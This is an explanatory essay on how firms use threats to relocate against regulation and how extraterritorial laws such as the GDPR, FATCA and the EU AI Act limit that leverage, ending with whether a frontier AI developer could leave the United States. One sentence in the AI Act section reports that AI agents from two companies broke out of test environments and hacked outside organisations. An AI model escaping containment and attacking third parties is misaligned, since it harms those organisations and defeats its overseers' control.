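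Governments also soften the rules they do pass, as the EU did with its free permits. Low leakage may then mean either that the concession worked or that firms would have stayed without it. Radaelli describes researchers at the Max Planck Institute in Cologne who looked for standards that would have been higher without competition, and reported finding some. Such claims depend on judging what a government would otherwise have done, which is harder to check than a count of factories.

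One way to test whether governments hold back for fear of losing firms is to see what they do once firms are less likely to leave. Average corporate tax rates in OECD countries stopped falling after the 2021 agreement on a global minimum tax, as we would expect if competition had been holding them down, though the pandemic may also have played a part.

When legislators hold back from regulating, that does not prove firms would have left, because legislators can overestimate the risk and companies have every reason to encourage them to. Going by Bartik's figures, most firms that receive a subsidy would probably have chosen the same location without it, but an official negotiating with one company cannot easily tell whether it is one of them.

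## Threatening to leave: exit as political leverage

A company that threatens to leave knows roughly what leaving would cost it, but the government does not. Both can see what the jurisdiction would lose, such as jobs, tax revenue or a service that voters use. The company can therefore gain from a threat it would never carry out, if officials think it might.

### When a threat works

A firm's threat to leave is credible when leaving would cost it less than complying, and effective when the government would lose more from the departure than it would gain from the rule.

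Suppose a rule is worth $100m a year to the public, whether or not the firm stays, and the firm's departure would cost the public $300m a year. Officials should drop the rule if they think the probability that it would drive the firm away is above one-third, because the expected loss would then exceed $100m. A firm that has no intention of leaving can therefore win by raising their estimate from 20% to 40%. It can study other locations, let journalists hear about talks with foreign governments, or let its investors make the threat that its managers would rather not make. A firm can do all of this at little expense even if it plans to stay, so officials learn little from it. They learn more when a firm signs a lease elsewhere or withdraws a product.

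The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), distinguished two ways people respond to an organisation that is letting them down: leaving (exit) and staying to complain (voice). A threat to leave combines the two, and officials take a complaint more seriously when the person making it could leave. Hirschman also argued that easy exit can weaken voice, since the people best able to argue for change may be the first to leave.

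The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business can restrain governments without making any threat. Officials need companies to invest and hire, but in a market economy they cannot order companies to do so. If a rule makes investment less profitable, companies invest less, voters lose jobs, and officials suffer at the next election. Officials who foresee this avoid such rules before anyone complains. Political scientists call this influence structural power.

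Lindblom's argument can explain why legislators drop a bill even though no firm has moved. It is less able to explain why governments pass many costly rules. The political scientist David Vogel pointed out that American business lost a long series of fights over pollution and consumer protection in the late 1960s and early 1970s.

### Five threats and their outcomes

| Threat | What the firm wanted | Did it leave? | What happened to the rule |
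|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Australia, 2021 | No compulsory payments to news publishers | No | Parliament passed it with amendments, after Google had begun signing deals |
| Meta, Australia, 2021 | The same | It blocked news for just over a week | The government made late concessions, and Meta then signed deals |
| Meta, Canada, from 2023 | No payments for news links | It blocked news but kept its platforms running | It took effect, but Meta pays nothing under it |
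| Uber, Austin, 2016–17 | No fingerprint checks on drivers | Yes, for about a year | The state of Texas overrode it |
| UBS, Switzerland, 2025–26 | A smaller increase in capital | No | The upper house softened it slightly, and the lower house has yet to vote |

### Paying for news

In January 2021 Google told an Australian Senate committee that it would withdraw its search engine from the country if a proposed law on payments to publishers went ahead. The threat was hard to believe. Google handled more than nine in ten Australian searches, and Microsoft publicly offered its search engine, Bing, as a replacement, so by leaving, Google would have given up a lucrative market to a competitor to avoid much smaller payments. Google began signing deals with large publishers before the law passed.

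Meta, then called Facebook, carried out its threat. On 18 February it blocked news on its Australian platform, and for a time the block also covered the pages of health and emergency services. Within a week the government agreed to amendments requiring the treasurer, before applying the law to a company, to give a month's notice and consider any deals the company had already made with publishers. A company could thus avoid compulsory arbitration by paying publishers enough voluntarily. Meta restored news and signed deals, but announced in 2024 that it would not renew them.

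Canada passed a similar law in June 2023. Google agreed to pay C$100m a year, less than the C$172m that officials had estimated it would owe under draft regulations. They had estimated that Meta would owe C$62m, but Meta blocked news instead of paying, and was still blocking it in November 2026, when MobileSyrup's *Meta says news 'very likely' to return to its platforms in Canada* (2026) was published.

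The Canadian law applied to platforms that made news available, so Meta could escape it by removing news. It kept its Canadian users and advertisers. Meta said news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds. The loss fell mostly on publishers, whom legislators had wanted to help. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that news outlets lost about 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram in the first year. Meta also had reason to accept some loss of its own, since other governments were considering similar laws.

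Canada now seems close to giving up on making platforms pay for news. In *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants*, Geist (2026) describes a federal budget that largely replaces that attempt with taxpayer funding, including about half a billion dollars in tax credits for journalists' wages. Geist, a law professor, has long criticised the news law, but the spending is a matter of record.

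If Canada modifies or lifts its Online News Act, Meta's news blackout may not be the main reason. Meta's head of public policy in Canada told Politico that trade talks with the United States would "very likely" resolve the matter. Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, calls this statement a pressure tactic and notes that Canada rescinded its digital services tax the year before. The culture minister has refused to discuss any talks with the company (Global News, *Talks with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal, Miller says*). If there is a deal, it will be hard to tell how much of it came from Meta's leverage and how much from Washington's.

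### Uber's year away from Austin

In December 2015 the city council of Austin, Texas, voted to require fingerprint checks for ride-hailing drivers. Uber and Lyft spent more than $8m on a local referendum to replace the rule, and warned that they would leave if they lost. They lost in May 2016 by 56% to 44% and stopped service two days later.

Austin did not give in. Several smaller companies, including the local non-profit RideAustin, accepted the fingerprint rule and took over the business, so the city lost less than the threat had implied. But Uber and Lyft were also lobbying the state legislature. In May 2017 Texas passed a law that replaced city rules on ride-hailing with a statewide licence and background checks without fingerprints, and both companies returned at once.

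The companies did leave, but the city kept its rule. They won by taking their complaint to the state government, which had always had the power to overrule the city. Leaving probably helped by keeping the dispute in the news, but lawmakers in other states passed similar laws without a walkout.

### UBS and the Swiss capital rules

In 2023 the Swiss government arranged for UBS to rescue its failing rival, Credit Suisse. UBS now has $1.6 trillion of assets, more than Switzerland's yearly economic output. The government proposed that UBS back the full value of its foreign subsidiaries with shareholders' money, to prevent losses abroad from causing the Swiss parent bank to fail. UBS must currently back about 45% that way and can cover another 17% with AT1 bonds, a cheaper form of capital that is written off or converted into shares if the bank gets into trouble. These figures come from Bilanz's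 *Nationalratskommission bestätigt dickeren UBS-Kapitalpuffer* (2026).

The threat that UBS would leave Switzerland came mostly from other people. Cevian, a Swedish investment firm with a large stake in the bank, said in September 2025 that UBS would have "no other realistic option" but to leave. The chair of UBS discussed a move with the American treasury secretary, and Swissinfo's *UBS chair talked to Scott Bessent about moving bank to US* describes the talks as part of an effort to pressure the Swiss government. Yet Bloomberg's *Ermotti Says Talk UBS Threatening to Leave Switzerland ‘Absurd’* quotes the chief executive, Sergio Ermotti, as insisting that "we never, ever threatened to leave". Swissinfo's *UBS boss Ermotti makes clearest Swiss exit threat* reports that in October 2026, with the vote going against the bank, Ermotti told analysts that UBS was assessing its ability to compete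 from Switzerland and that "a passport is not enough nowadays".

Moving abroad might save UBS only slightly more than the Swiss tax it would have to pay to leave. In its published answers on the reform, UBS estimates that full backing would cost it about $1.6bn a year. Parliament is now considering 90% backing instead of 100%. If the yearly cost falls in proportion to the increase from today's 45%, it would be about $1.3bn. At a discount rate of 10%, avoiding that cost permanently would be worth $13bn today. finews' *What UBS Is Really Worried About* cites a tax professor's estimate that the Swiss tax bill for a move would be up to 10bn francs, or about $12.5bn.

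That comparison leaves out lost clients, years of legal work and whatever capital rules UBS would face in its new home. It also relies on the bank's own cost estimate and the highest figure for the tax. The sums are close enough that a Swiss official could not rule out a move, but they hardly support the claim that the bank has no other option. Bilanz's *Lex UBS* (2026) reports that some large clients have told a UBS adviser they do not want to deal with a foreign bank, though that adviser's clients had not yet withdrawn money.

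Nordea, a Scandinavian bank, set a precedent when it moved its headquarters from Stockholm to Helsinki in 2018 after a dispute over capital, but it is a fraction of UBS's size (Swissinfo's *UBS*, an article from the Financial Times). After UBS's bailout in 2008, an earlier chief executive reportedly raised the possibility of leaving over new rules, but the bank played the reports down (City AM's *UBS may quit Switzerland*) and stayed in Switzerland.

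The Swiss Bank Employees Association has warned that up to 12,000 jobs could go if UBS moved its headquarters. The association was urging lawmakers to compromise, so this figure is best read as an upper limit. Switzerland would also lose tax revenue, but it would face less of the risk that the rule addresses, because another government would become responsible for the parent bank in a crisis. A threat to leave is weaker when the rule protects the public from the firm itself, because the firm's departure would achieve part of the rule's purpose. finews' *Is Politics Driving UBS Out of Switzerland?* (2026) describes a departure as a scenario that the authorities apparently never examined.

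So far UBS has gained little. On 23 September 2026 the upper house voted 29 to 16 for 90% backing, all of it with shareholders' money, according to trend.at's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament* (2026). UBS would need about $16bn of extra capital, against more than $20bn under the government's plan. Ermotti had called a version that allowed some AT1 bonds "bearable", but the upper house rejected it. In November a committee of the lower house backed 90% by 13 votes to 12. The full house is due to take up the bill in December. Opponents could then force a referendum, where a bank's threat to leave might well backfire.

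The threat may have helped lower the figure from 100% to 90%, but the ordinary argument that Swiss banks must compete with foreign ones may have helped too. Cevian has meanwhile cut its own stake (Colliander, 2026, *Bakslag för UBS*), though selling shares costs much less than moving a bank.

### AI companies and the European Union

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. He objected to a draft that might have treated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 as high-risk. Two days later, after European politicians had accused the company of blackmail, he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

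Carrying out OpenAI's threat to leave the EU, like Google's in Australia, would have meant giving up a large market to rivals. The threat was also a conditional remark about a draft, so calling it a bluff may overstate how planned it was. Lobbying seems to have worked better for OpenAI. In a 2022 paper that Time magazine later published, the company asked EU officials not to class general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves. The final Act does not do so, though it places separate duties on the most capable models. Other companies and several governments also wanted changes, so OpenAI's lobbying does not fully explain the result. OpenAI stayed in the EU, and in 2025 it signed the voluntary code that helps developers meet those duties.

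### California's bills and OpenAI's restructuring

California's Senate Bill 1047 (2024) would have required developers of very expensive models to test for and guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI wrote to its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Wiener replied that this made no sense because the bill covered any developer doing business in California, so moving its headquarters out of state would not exempt a company.

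Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which looks like the worry Lindblom described. But his stated objection was that the bill singled out models by size and cost instead of by how risky their use was. A year later he signed a narrower law, Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The warnings about departures may have helped weaken the first bill, but they did not keep California from regulating.

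In 2025, OpenAI sought to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had power over the charitable assets involved. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the restructuring. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. In October, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, allowed the restructuring and announced concessions from OpenAI, including a commitment to stay in the state.

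Altman said OpenAI had told Bonta that it would not threaten to leave if the state sued. The commitment shows that a firm can use its location to bargain without making a threat, since a promise to stay has value only if officials think the firm could leave. Moving might not have freed OpenAI from Bonta's oversight, because charitable assets built up in California remain the state's concern after the headquarters moves.

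### Colorado's list of departures

Colorado passed a law in 2024 to protect people from discrimination by AI systems in decisions about jobs, health care and other important matters. Legislators postponed it in 2025, and in May 2026 they introduced a bill to replace it with a narrower law that would take effect even later. PYMNTS's *Colorado, Once a Startup Haven, Now Faces Exodus* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes the campaign around the rewrite. More than 300 business leaders had argued that regulation was pushing companies out.

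Their main figure, from a chamber of commerce with an interest in lighter rules, was that Colorado had lost workers linked to 98 companies since 2019. The count starts five years before the AI law existed and includes companies that considered Colorado but chose somewhere else. It also doesn't subtract arrivals. Governor Jared Polis said that "far more" companies were moving in than leaving, but he had an interest in saying so and gave no comparable count.

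The cases of the named companies are also inconclusive. Palantir, a data-analysis company, moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami in 2026 after listing the AI law as a possible burden in its securities filings. Companies use those filings to warn investors about almost anything that might hurt them, so the mention does not show that the law caused the move. The head of Boom Supersonic, an aircraft maker, said "we might leave" while complaining about regulatory delays to its projects, and the wider campaign also concerned environmental reviews and labour rules. One of the law's sponsors, Brianna Titone, called the relocation threats "a scare tactic".

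The law also applied to companies that did business in Colorado, so they could not have escaped it by moving their headquarters. Other causes of the rewrite are easier to document. Elon Musk's xAI had sued to overturn the law, the US Justice Department had joined the suit, and Polis agreed with the White House that federal law should override state AI rules. Colorado is good evidence that talk of departures accompanied a retreat from regulation, but only weak evidence that AI rules drove companies away, especially since the law had not yet taken effect.

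### What separates a bluff from leverage

An official facing a threat can first check what the rule attaches to. If it would still apply after the move, as in California and Colorado, leaving does not free the firm from it. The firm may still leave out of irritation or for lower taxes, but then dropping the rule might not keep it there. Officials can also check whether other firms would replace the one that leaves. Austin had other ride-hailing companies within weeks, but Canadian publishers had no comparable replacement for Facebook.

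A firm that cannot afford to leave a market may still be able to withdraw one product from it. The firm in the opening example would lose $300m a year by leaving a market to avoid a rule that costs it $40m. But if the rule applies to only one product, which earns $10m a year, the firm is $30m a year better off withdrawing it than complying. The threat is therefore credible, and the firm can bring the product back as soon as the government gives way. Its leverage depends on whether people outside the firm value the product much more than the firm does, as publishers did with Facebook's news links.

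AI developers sell many features built on a few models. A developer would lose a great deal by withholding its best model from Europe, because most of its products depend on that model. It would lose little by withholding a single feature, and some companies have already released AI products late in Europe. A threat to leave the United States altogether is even weaker if the government could block the move, as Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues.

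## Rules that follow the firm: extraterritorial law and market access

California's Senate Bill 1047 would still have covered an AI developer that moved its headquarters out of the state. Some laws even apply to firms with no office in the territory. This extraterritorial jurisdiction can remove most of the gain from relocating, but only if the government has power over something the firm values, such as its customers, property or payments.

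### Legal grounds for reaching abroad

A state's authority applies mainly within its own territory. To regulate firms elsewhere, it needs some other connection to them, and that connection determines what a firm must give up to escape the state's rules.

| Connection | Example | What a firm must give up to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | The United States taxes companies incorporated there on foreign profits | Its place of incorporation |
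| Effects | American antitrust law covers foreign cartels that raise American prices | The conduct that causes the effect |
| Sale into the market | Imported toys must meet EU safety rules | Its customers in that market |
| Currency | American sanctions cover payments that pass through American banks | The use of dollars |
| Technology | American export controls cover some foreign chips made with American tools | The tools |

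A firm that can easily reincorporate in another country can escape rules based on its nationality, but rules based on where it sells still apply after it moves, just as a ship that changes its flag is still subject to port inspections.

An American appeals court established the effects test in 1945, in a case about foreign aluminium producers that had agreed through a Swiss company to limit their output. The court held that American antitrust law covered agreements made abroad if they were meant to affect US imports and did so, regardless of where the producers had their headquarters.

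American law can reach firms that sell nothing to Americans if they use dollars or American technology. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9bn for moving dollars through the American financial system for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, which were under American sanctions. In 2020 the United States stopped Taiwanese factories from making advanced chips for the Chinese company Huawei, a rule that applied to the factories because they used American equipment. A bank or chipmaker could escape such rules only by giving up dollars or American machines, which would cost most of them far more than complying.

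### When one market's rules spread

A government that controls access to its market decides what firms may sell there. Firms sometimes follow its rules in other countries too, because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. David Vogel named this the California effect in 1995, and the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the European version the Brussels effect. Josephson, in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes a de facto form, in which companies voluntarily adopt the strict standard everywhere, from a de jure form, in which other governments copy it. Congress copied California's standard in 1990, when it raised national car-emission standards to the state's level.

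Bradford's 2020 book gives five conditions for the Brussels effect. The market must be large compared with the firm's other markets, or the firm may leave. The government must have the regulatory capacity to detect and punish violations. Its standards must be strict, because a firm that already follows a tougher rule elsewhere has nothing to change. What it regulates must be unable to move to another jurisdiction, which rules out ships' registrations and much financial capital. Finally, it must be hard for the firm to sell different versions of the product in different markets.

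The obstacle to splitting may be legal, technical or economic. Two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another, so a merger needs the approval of the strictest competition authority. Google could not easily tell which of its users were European, so by Bradford's account it adjusted its data practices worldwide. In the economic case, a firm sells one version everywhere if

*cost of making a second version > cost of following the strict rule in other markets*

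Suppose an EU rule makes an AI developer remove some material from its training data. This makes the model slightly worse and would cost the developer $100m in sales outside Europe. Training a second model for those customers would cost $500m, so the developer sells the European version everywhere. If the rule instead requires a label on a chatbot's answers, and showing the label only to European users costs $1m, the developer will do that if showing it elsewhere would cost more.

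### Data protection and the firm that did not pay

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to firms on two main grounds, which the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2018* (2019) call establishment and targeting. A firm with an office in the EU must follow the regulation when it handles personal data in connection with that office's activities. A firm without one must follow it when it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there.

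Inside Privacy's *EDPB adopts final version of guidelines on territorial scope of the GDPR* points out that these tests apply to each use of data rather than to the firm as a whole. That is why Facebook's change of contracts worked for its users outside Europe but would not have worked for those in Europe.

European authorities have announced €7.1bn in fines since 2018, including about €1.2bn in the latest year, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). Nine of the ten largest fines were against big technology companies. Ireland imposed the largest, €1.2bn, on Meta in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. That was about 1% of Meta's revenue that year, against a legal maximum of 4%. The totals overstate what governments have collected, because companies have overturned some fines and are still contesting others. TikTok, for example, is appealing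 against a €530m fine, according to RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines*.

Collecting fines from a firm with no European office is much harder. Clearview AI, an American company, has gathered more than 60 billion images for a facial-recognition database it sells mainly to police. France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined it a total of nearly €100m, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). In April 2025, the Greek newsroom Solomon (2025) reported that Clearview had paid nothing. The company did not contest most of the decisions, according to CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*.

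Clearview could ignore the regulators because it had no European property for them to seize, and American courts generally refuse to collect another government's penalties. The privacy group noyb has since filed a criminal complaint in Austria, which could expose Clearview's managers to arrest when they travel to Europe.

### FATCA and the 30% withholding tax

The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010 avoids this problem by taking money before it leaves the United States. Congress wanted to find Americans who were hiding savings abroad, but it could not give orders to foreign banks. Most large foreign banks, however, hold American shares and bonds for themselves or their customers. FATCA requires foreign banks to report the identities, balances and income of their American customers. If a bank refuses, anyone in the United States who pays it interest or dividends must withhold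 30% of the payment.

A foreign bank that holds $1bn of American bonds paying 4% a year would lose $12m of its $40m in yearly interest if it refused to report. To escape, it would have to give up American investments, because moving its headquarters to another foreign country would not help.

Privacy laws in many countries prevented banks from giving customers' details to the United States, so more than 100 governments made agreements with it. Under most of these agreements, banks report to their own tax authority, which passes the data on. The OECD later built a similar system for exchanging account data among other countries, so the approach also spread into their laws. The United States has not joined that system.

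FATCA has produced many reports but little measurable revenue. Congress's tax staff had forecast $8.7bn over ten years. In 2022 the US Treasury's inspector general for tax found that the IRS had spent $574m on the law and could document only about $14m in revenue from enforcing it. Many reports lacked a valid taxpayer number, so they were hard to match with tax returns. The true gain is larger, because the $14m leaves out tax from people who declared their accounts because they expected their banks to report the accounts. Some foreign banks also closed Americans' accounts to avoid the paperwork, which mostly hurt ordinary customers living abroad.

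### A carbon charge at the border

The EU's carbon border charge applies to goods when they enter the EU. Since January 2026, importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity have owed a charge for the carbon dioxide that producers emitted abroad, with the first payments due in 2027. The charge starts small and will grow as the EU phases out free carbon permits for its own manufacturers, a process due to finish in 2034.

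Suppose making a tonne of steel releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide, and an EU permit costs €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide. A steelmaker that moved its furnace to a country with no carbon price and shipped the steel back would save €160 on permits for each tonne of steel, but once the EU's border charge applied in full, its customer would owe €160 at the border. If the new country charged €20 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the EU would deduct the €40 already paid and collect €120. A foreign government that sets its own carbon price can therefore keep money that would otherwise go to the EU, much as a low-tax country can keep revenue from going to other governments by adopting a local top-up tax.

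In October 2025, the EU exempted companies that import less than 50 tonnes of goods a year from its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. The change exempted about 90% of importers but kept about 99% of the emissions within the scheme. During the earlier trial phase, fewer than 10% of affected German companies met the first reporting deadline, according to press reports.

A more lasting weakness is that producers can split their output by market. Suppose a foreign company runs a clean steel plant and a dirty one, and sends half of each plant's output to Europe. It can instead send Europe all the clean steel and sell the dirty steel elsewhere. Its European customers then pay less, but its emissions do not fall. Manufacturers can also use untaxed steel in finished goods outside the scheme, such as washing machines. The Commission proposed in December 2025 to extend the scheme to about 180 such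 products. It is too early to tell how much production the charge will keep in Europe.

### What brings an AI developer under EU law

Whether the EU AI Act applies to a firm depends mainly on where its AI is sold. *Article 2* covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers foreign providers and deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their work) if someone uses the system's output in the EU.

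According to *Recital 22*, in the Act's preamble, the output clause is meant to prevent circumvention. Without it, a German employer could avoid the Act by sending job applications to a contractor in India, whose AI system would rank the candidates and return a list. Nobody would have sold or run the system in the EU, but it would still affect people looking for work there.

The recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while Article 2 covers output that "is used" there. The difference could matter if an American consultancy uses AI to write a report for a client in Chicago, and the client then forwards it to Paris. A recital can guide a court's reading of an article but cannot override it, so the consultancy cannot be sure it would be exempt because it did not intend the report to be used in the EU.

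The output clause applies to AI systems but does not mention general-purpose models. A developer that kept its model off the EU market would therefore avoid the duties for models. The rules for systems could still apply if Europeans used the output of a product built on the model.

### The Commission's powers over models

The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control.

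According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the EU AI Office can demand documents, then evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary, and then request changes. Under *Article 93* (European Commission), the requested changes can include restricting a model's sale, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it.

A provider that fails to comply with such a request risks a fine. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a provider that withholds information or refuses access for an evaluation. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

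For a developer with large European sales, losing the market would be worse than paying the fine. A developer with a turnover of €20bn, a fifth of it from the EU, would face a maximum fine of €600m, while withdrawing all its models would cost it €4bn a year in revenue. If only 2% of its turnover, or €400m, came from the EU, the maximum fine would exceed a year's European revenue, and the developer might prefer to leave before the Commission acted.

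The Commission has not yet fined anyone under these powers. In October 2026 it sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked outside organisations that summer. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts some research and testing.

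Both companies have offices and paying customers in Europe, which gives the Commission leverage over them that national regulators never had over Clearview. They also cannot choose a lenient national regulator, as a crypto firm can, because the Commission itself enforces the rules for models.

Its main weakness is a shortage of staff. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most advanced models as small, and cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission is recruiting. Even with more staff, the office may struggle to tell when a developer is withholding information, because it depends on developers for most of its technical information.

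The large developers are so far adapting their products to the Act. OpenAI said it was publishing summaries of its training data, and Google and Meta said they would adopt tools for marking AI-generated content (Axios, *Europe's AI Act gets real*, 2026). This is expected given the cost of compliance. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 for bringing some AI systems and models into compliance. A frontier developer would probably pay more, but the cost would have to be vastly higher to justify leaving the European market.

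Some of these duties are likely to spread beyond Europe, because a developer cannot easily confine them to its European business. Anyone in the world can read a published training-data summary. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) note in *Global AI Governance Overview* that the copyright commitments in the EU's code of practice cover training data from anywhere, so a developer that had signed the code would breach it by training on a pirate website run from Ukraine. The code is voluntary, but a signatory that wanted to ignore those commitments for customers outside Europe would have to train a separate model. A developer could much more easily limit labels on a chatbot's answers to Europe.

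### Which California rules would spread

California also regulates firms based elsewhere if they do business in the state. Its 2018 privacy law covers companies above a certain size that do business there, and a 2024 law requires developers to publish information about the data used to train generative AI they offer to Californians. The state has some legal room to do this. In 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected pork producers' challenge to a California law that bans selling meat from pigs whose mothers were kept in cramped pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states.

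Josephson, writing in 2022, used Bradford's conditions to estimate how likely three kinds of AI rule were to spread from California.

| California rule | Chance of spreading | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements for models trained on Californians' personal data | About 80% | Developers cannot find and remove all of that data |
| Safety requirements for models trained with more than a set amount of compute | About 20% | The rule had little public support, and developers could offer a less-trained version |
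| Rules based on risk, like the EU's | About 80% | Rules in two large markets would reinforce each other |

The estimates depend largely on how early in production a developer would have to separate the California version from the rest. Developers choose training data near the start, so making a second version with different data means repeating most of the work. To stay under a compute threshold, a developer could save a copy of the model partway through training and sell that copy in California and the finished model elsewhere.

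Josephson also considers a rule that applies only to models built in California and expects it to fail even inside the state. Google already had data centres in Nevada and none in California, so it could train a model across the border without moving its engineers.

These percentages are one person's judgement, and later events have undercut the low figure for compute rules. Josephson found no public appetite for regulating models by size, but California's legislature passed such a bill two years later, and the law that Governor Newsom signed in 2025 uses a compute threshold. Selling Californians a half-trained model also looks unattractive when rivals offer finished ones, and it would not exempt a large developer from publishing its safety framework under the 2025 law. The estimate for training data has a different weakness, since a developer with no staff, property or customers in California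 could ignore the rule as Clearview ignored the GDPR.

### Courts that stop at the border

Judges can limit a law's reach abroad even when firms cannot. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. In 2010 the Supreme Court used this presumption to stop Australian investors from suing an Australian bank under American securities law, even though part of the alleged fraud had taken place in Florida. Such a presumption matters less when legislators state a law's reach explicitly, as the EU did in Article 2.

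The EU's highest court has also limited where EU law applies. EU law lets people ask search engines to remove some outdated or irrelevant results about them. In 2019 the court held that Google had to remove such results from the European versions of its search engine, but that EU law did not require worldwide removal. Google could therefore keep showing the results elsewhere, so the strict EU standard did not spread to other countries.

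### Retaliation by other governments

A firm's home government can also defend it by threatening the government that made the rule. The United States obtained its exemption from parts of the global minimum tax this way, and it has put similar pressure on Europe over its digital rules. In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and regulations burdened American companies. That December the EU fined the social network X €120m under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. The US trade representative's office then named European companies, including SAP and Spotify, that could face fees or restrictions in America. The State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner most closely associated with the law, from entering the country.

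American pressure has not stopped EU enforcement. In January 2026 the Commission opened another investigation of X, over sexually explicit images linked to its AI tool Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. American pressure may have contributed, but the Commission had linked the delay to unfinished technical standards, and many European companies wanted it too. The EU did not postpone enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models, which matter most to American frontier developers.

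The EU has been less successful at shielding its firms from American law. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU forbade European companies to comply with them. Large companies such as the oil producer Total and the shipping line Maersk pulled out of Iran anyway, because they had far more to lose in America.

A developer's exposure to foreign rules therefore depends partly on which government will defend it. An American AI company that moved to a small country would still come under the AI Act whenever it sold its models in the EU, but it could no longer count on Washington to threaten tariffs on its behalf.

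## Could a frontier AI developer leave?

Most frontier AI developers are American. A developer that wanted to escape a state's law could move to another state, but it would have to leave the country to escape federal law.

Leaving California would be fairly easy. No state can stop a company from moving to another, and the staff would not need visas. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, lists Delaware as the company's place of incorporation and San Francisco as its head office. Two of the company's largest computing sites are in Indiana and Tennessee, so it would mostly have to move people. But it would gain little by leaving, because California has generally written its AI rules to cover developers that do business in the state.

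A developer that left the United States could escape more. Federal rules on training models in the country would no longer apply to it, though rules on selling to Americans still would. But it would have to take enough of its resources with it to keep up with the rivals that stayed, and the government might try to stop it from leaving.

### What a developer would have to move

| | If the government does not object | If the government objects |
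|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Months of paperwork | Little use without the rest |
| Chips and data centres | Years to move or replace | It can refuse export licences for the chips |
| Power contracts | Cannot move | Cannot move |
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Hours | It could make sending them abroad a crime |
| Staff | Months, though many would stay behind | Individuals can still leave |
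| Capital | Slow to replace | It may be able to freeze transactions |
| Customers | No need to move | It could cut off American ones |

Compute is the main obstacle. In early 2026, a dispute with the Pentagon led some Europeans to hope that Anthropic would move. *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* (Leicht, March 2026) compares what the company would leave behind with what Europe could offer. About a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips were coming online for Anthropic, at a campus using 2.2 gigawatts of power. Europe's entire public supercomputing programme had roughly 57,000 accelerators, the chips that do most AI computing. The ratio of nearly 18 to one is only a rough guide, because the chips differ in computing power and the European figure leaves out private data centres.

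Anthropic has since added far more American capacity. A May announcement published by GIC, a Singaporean state fund that invests in Anthropic, lists agreements for up to five gigawatts from Amazon and five from Google and the chip designer Broadcom. Running ten gigawatts for a year would take about 88 terawatt-hours of electricity, more than Austria uses. Anthropic also rents Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts it at more than 220,000 chips, nearly four times as many as the European programme had in March.

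A developer that moved to Europe would probably still depend on American suppliers. In *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, Toma (2026) estimates that the United States controls about three-quarters of the world's frontier AI compute and that American companies supply around 70% of Europe's cloud market.

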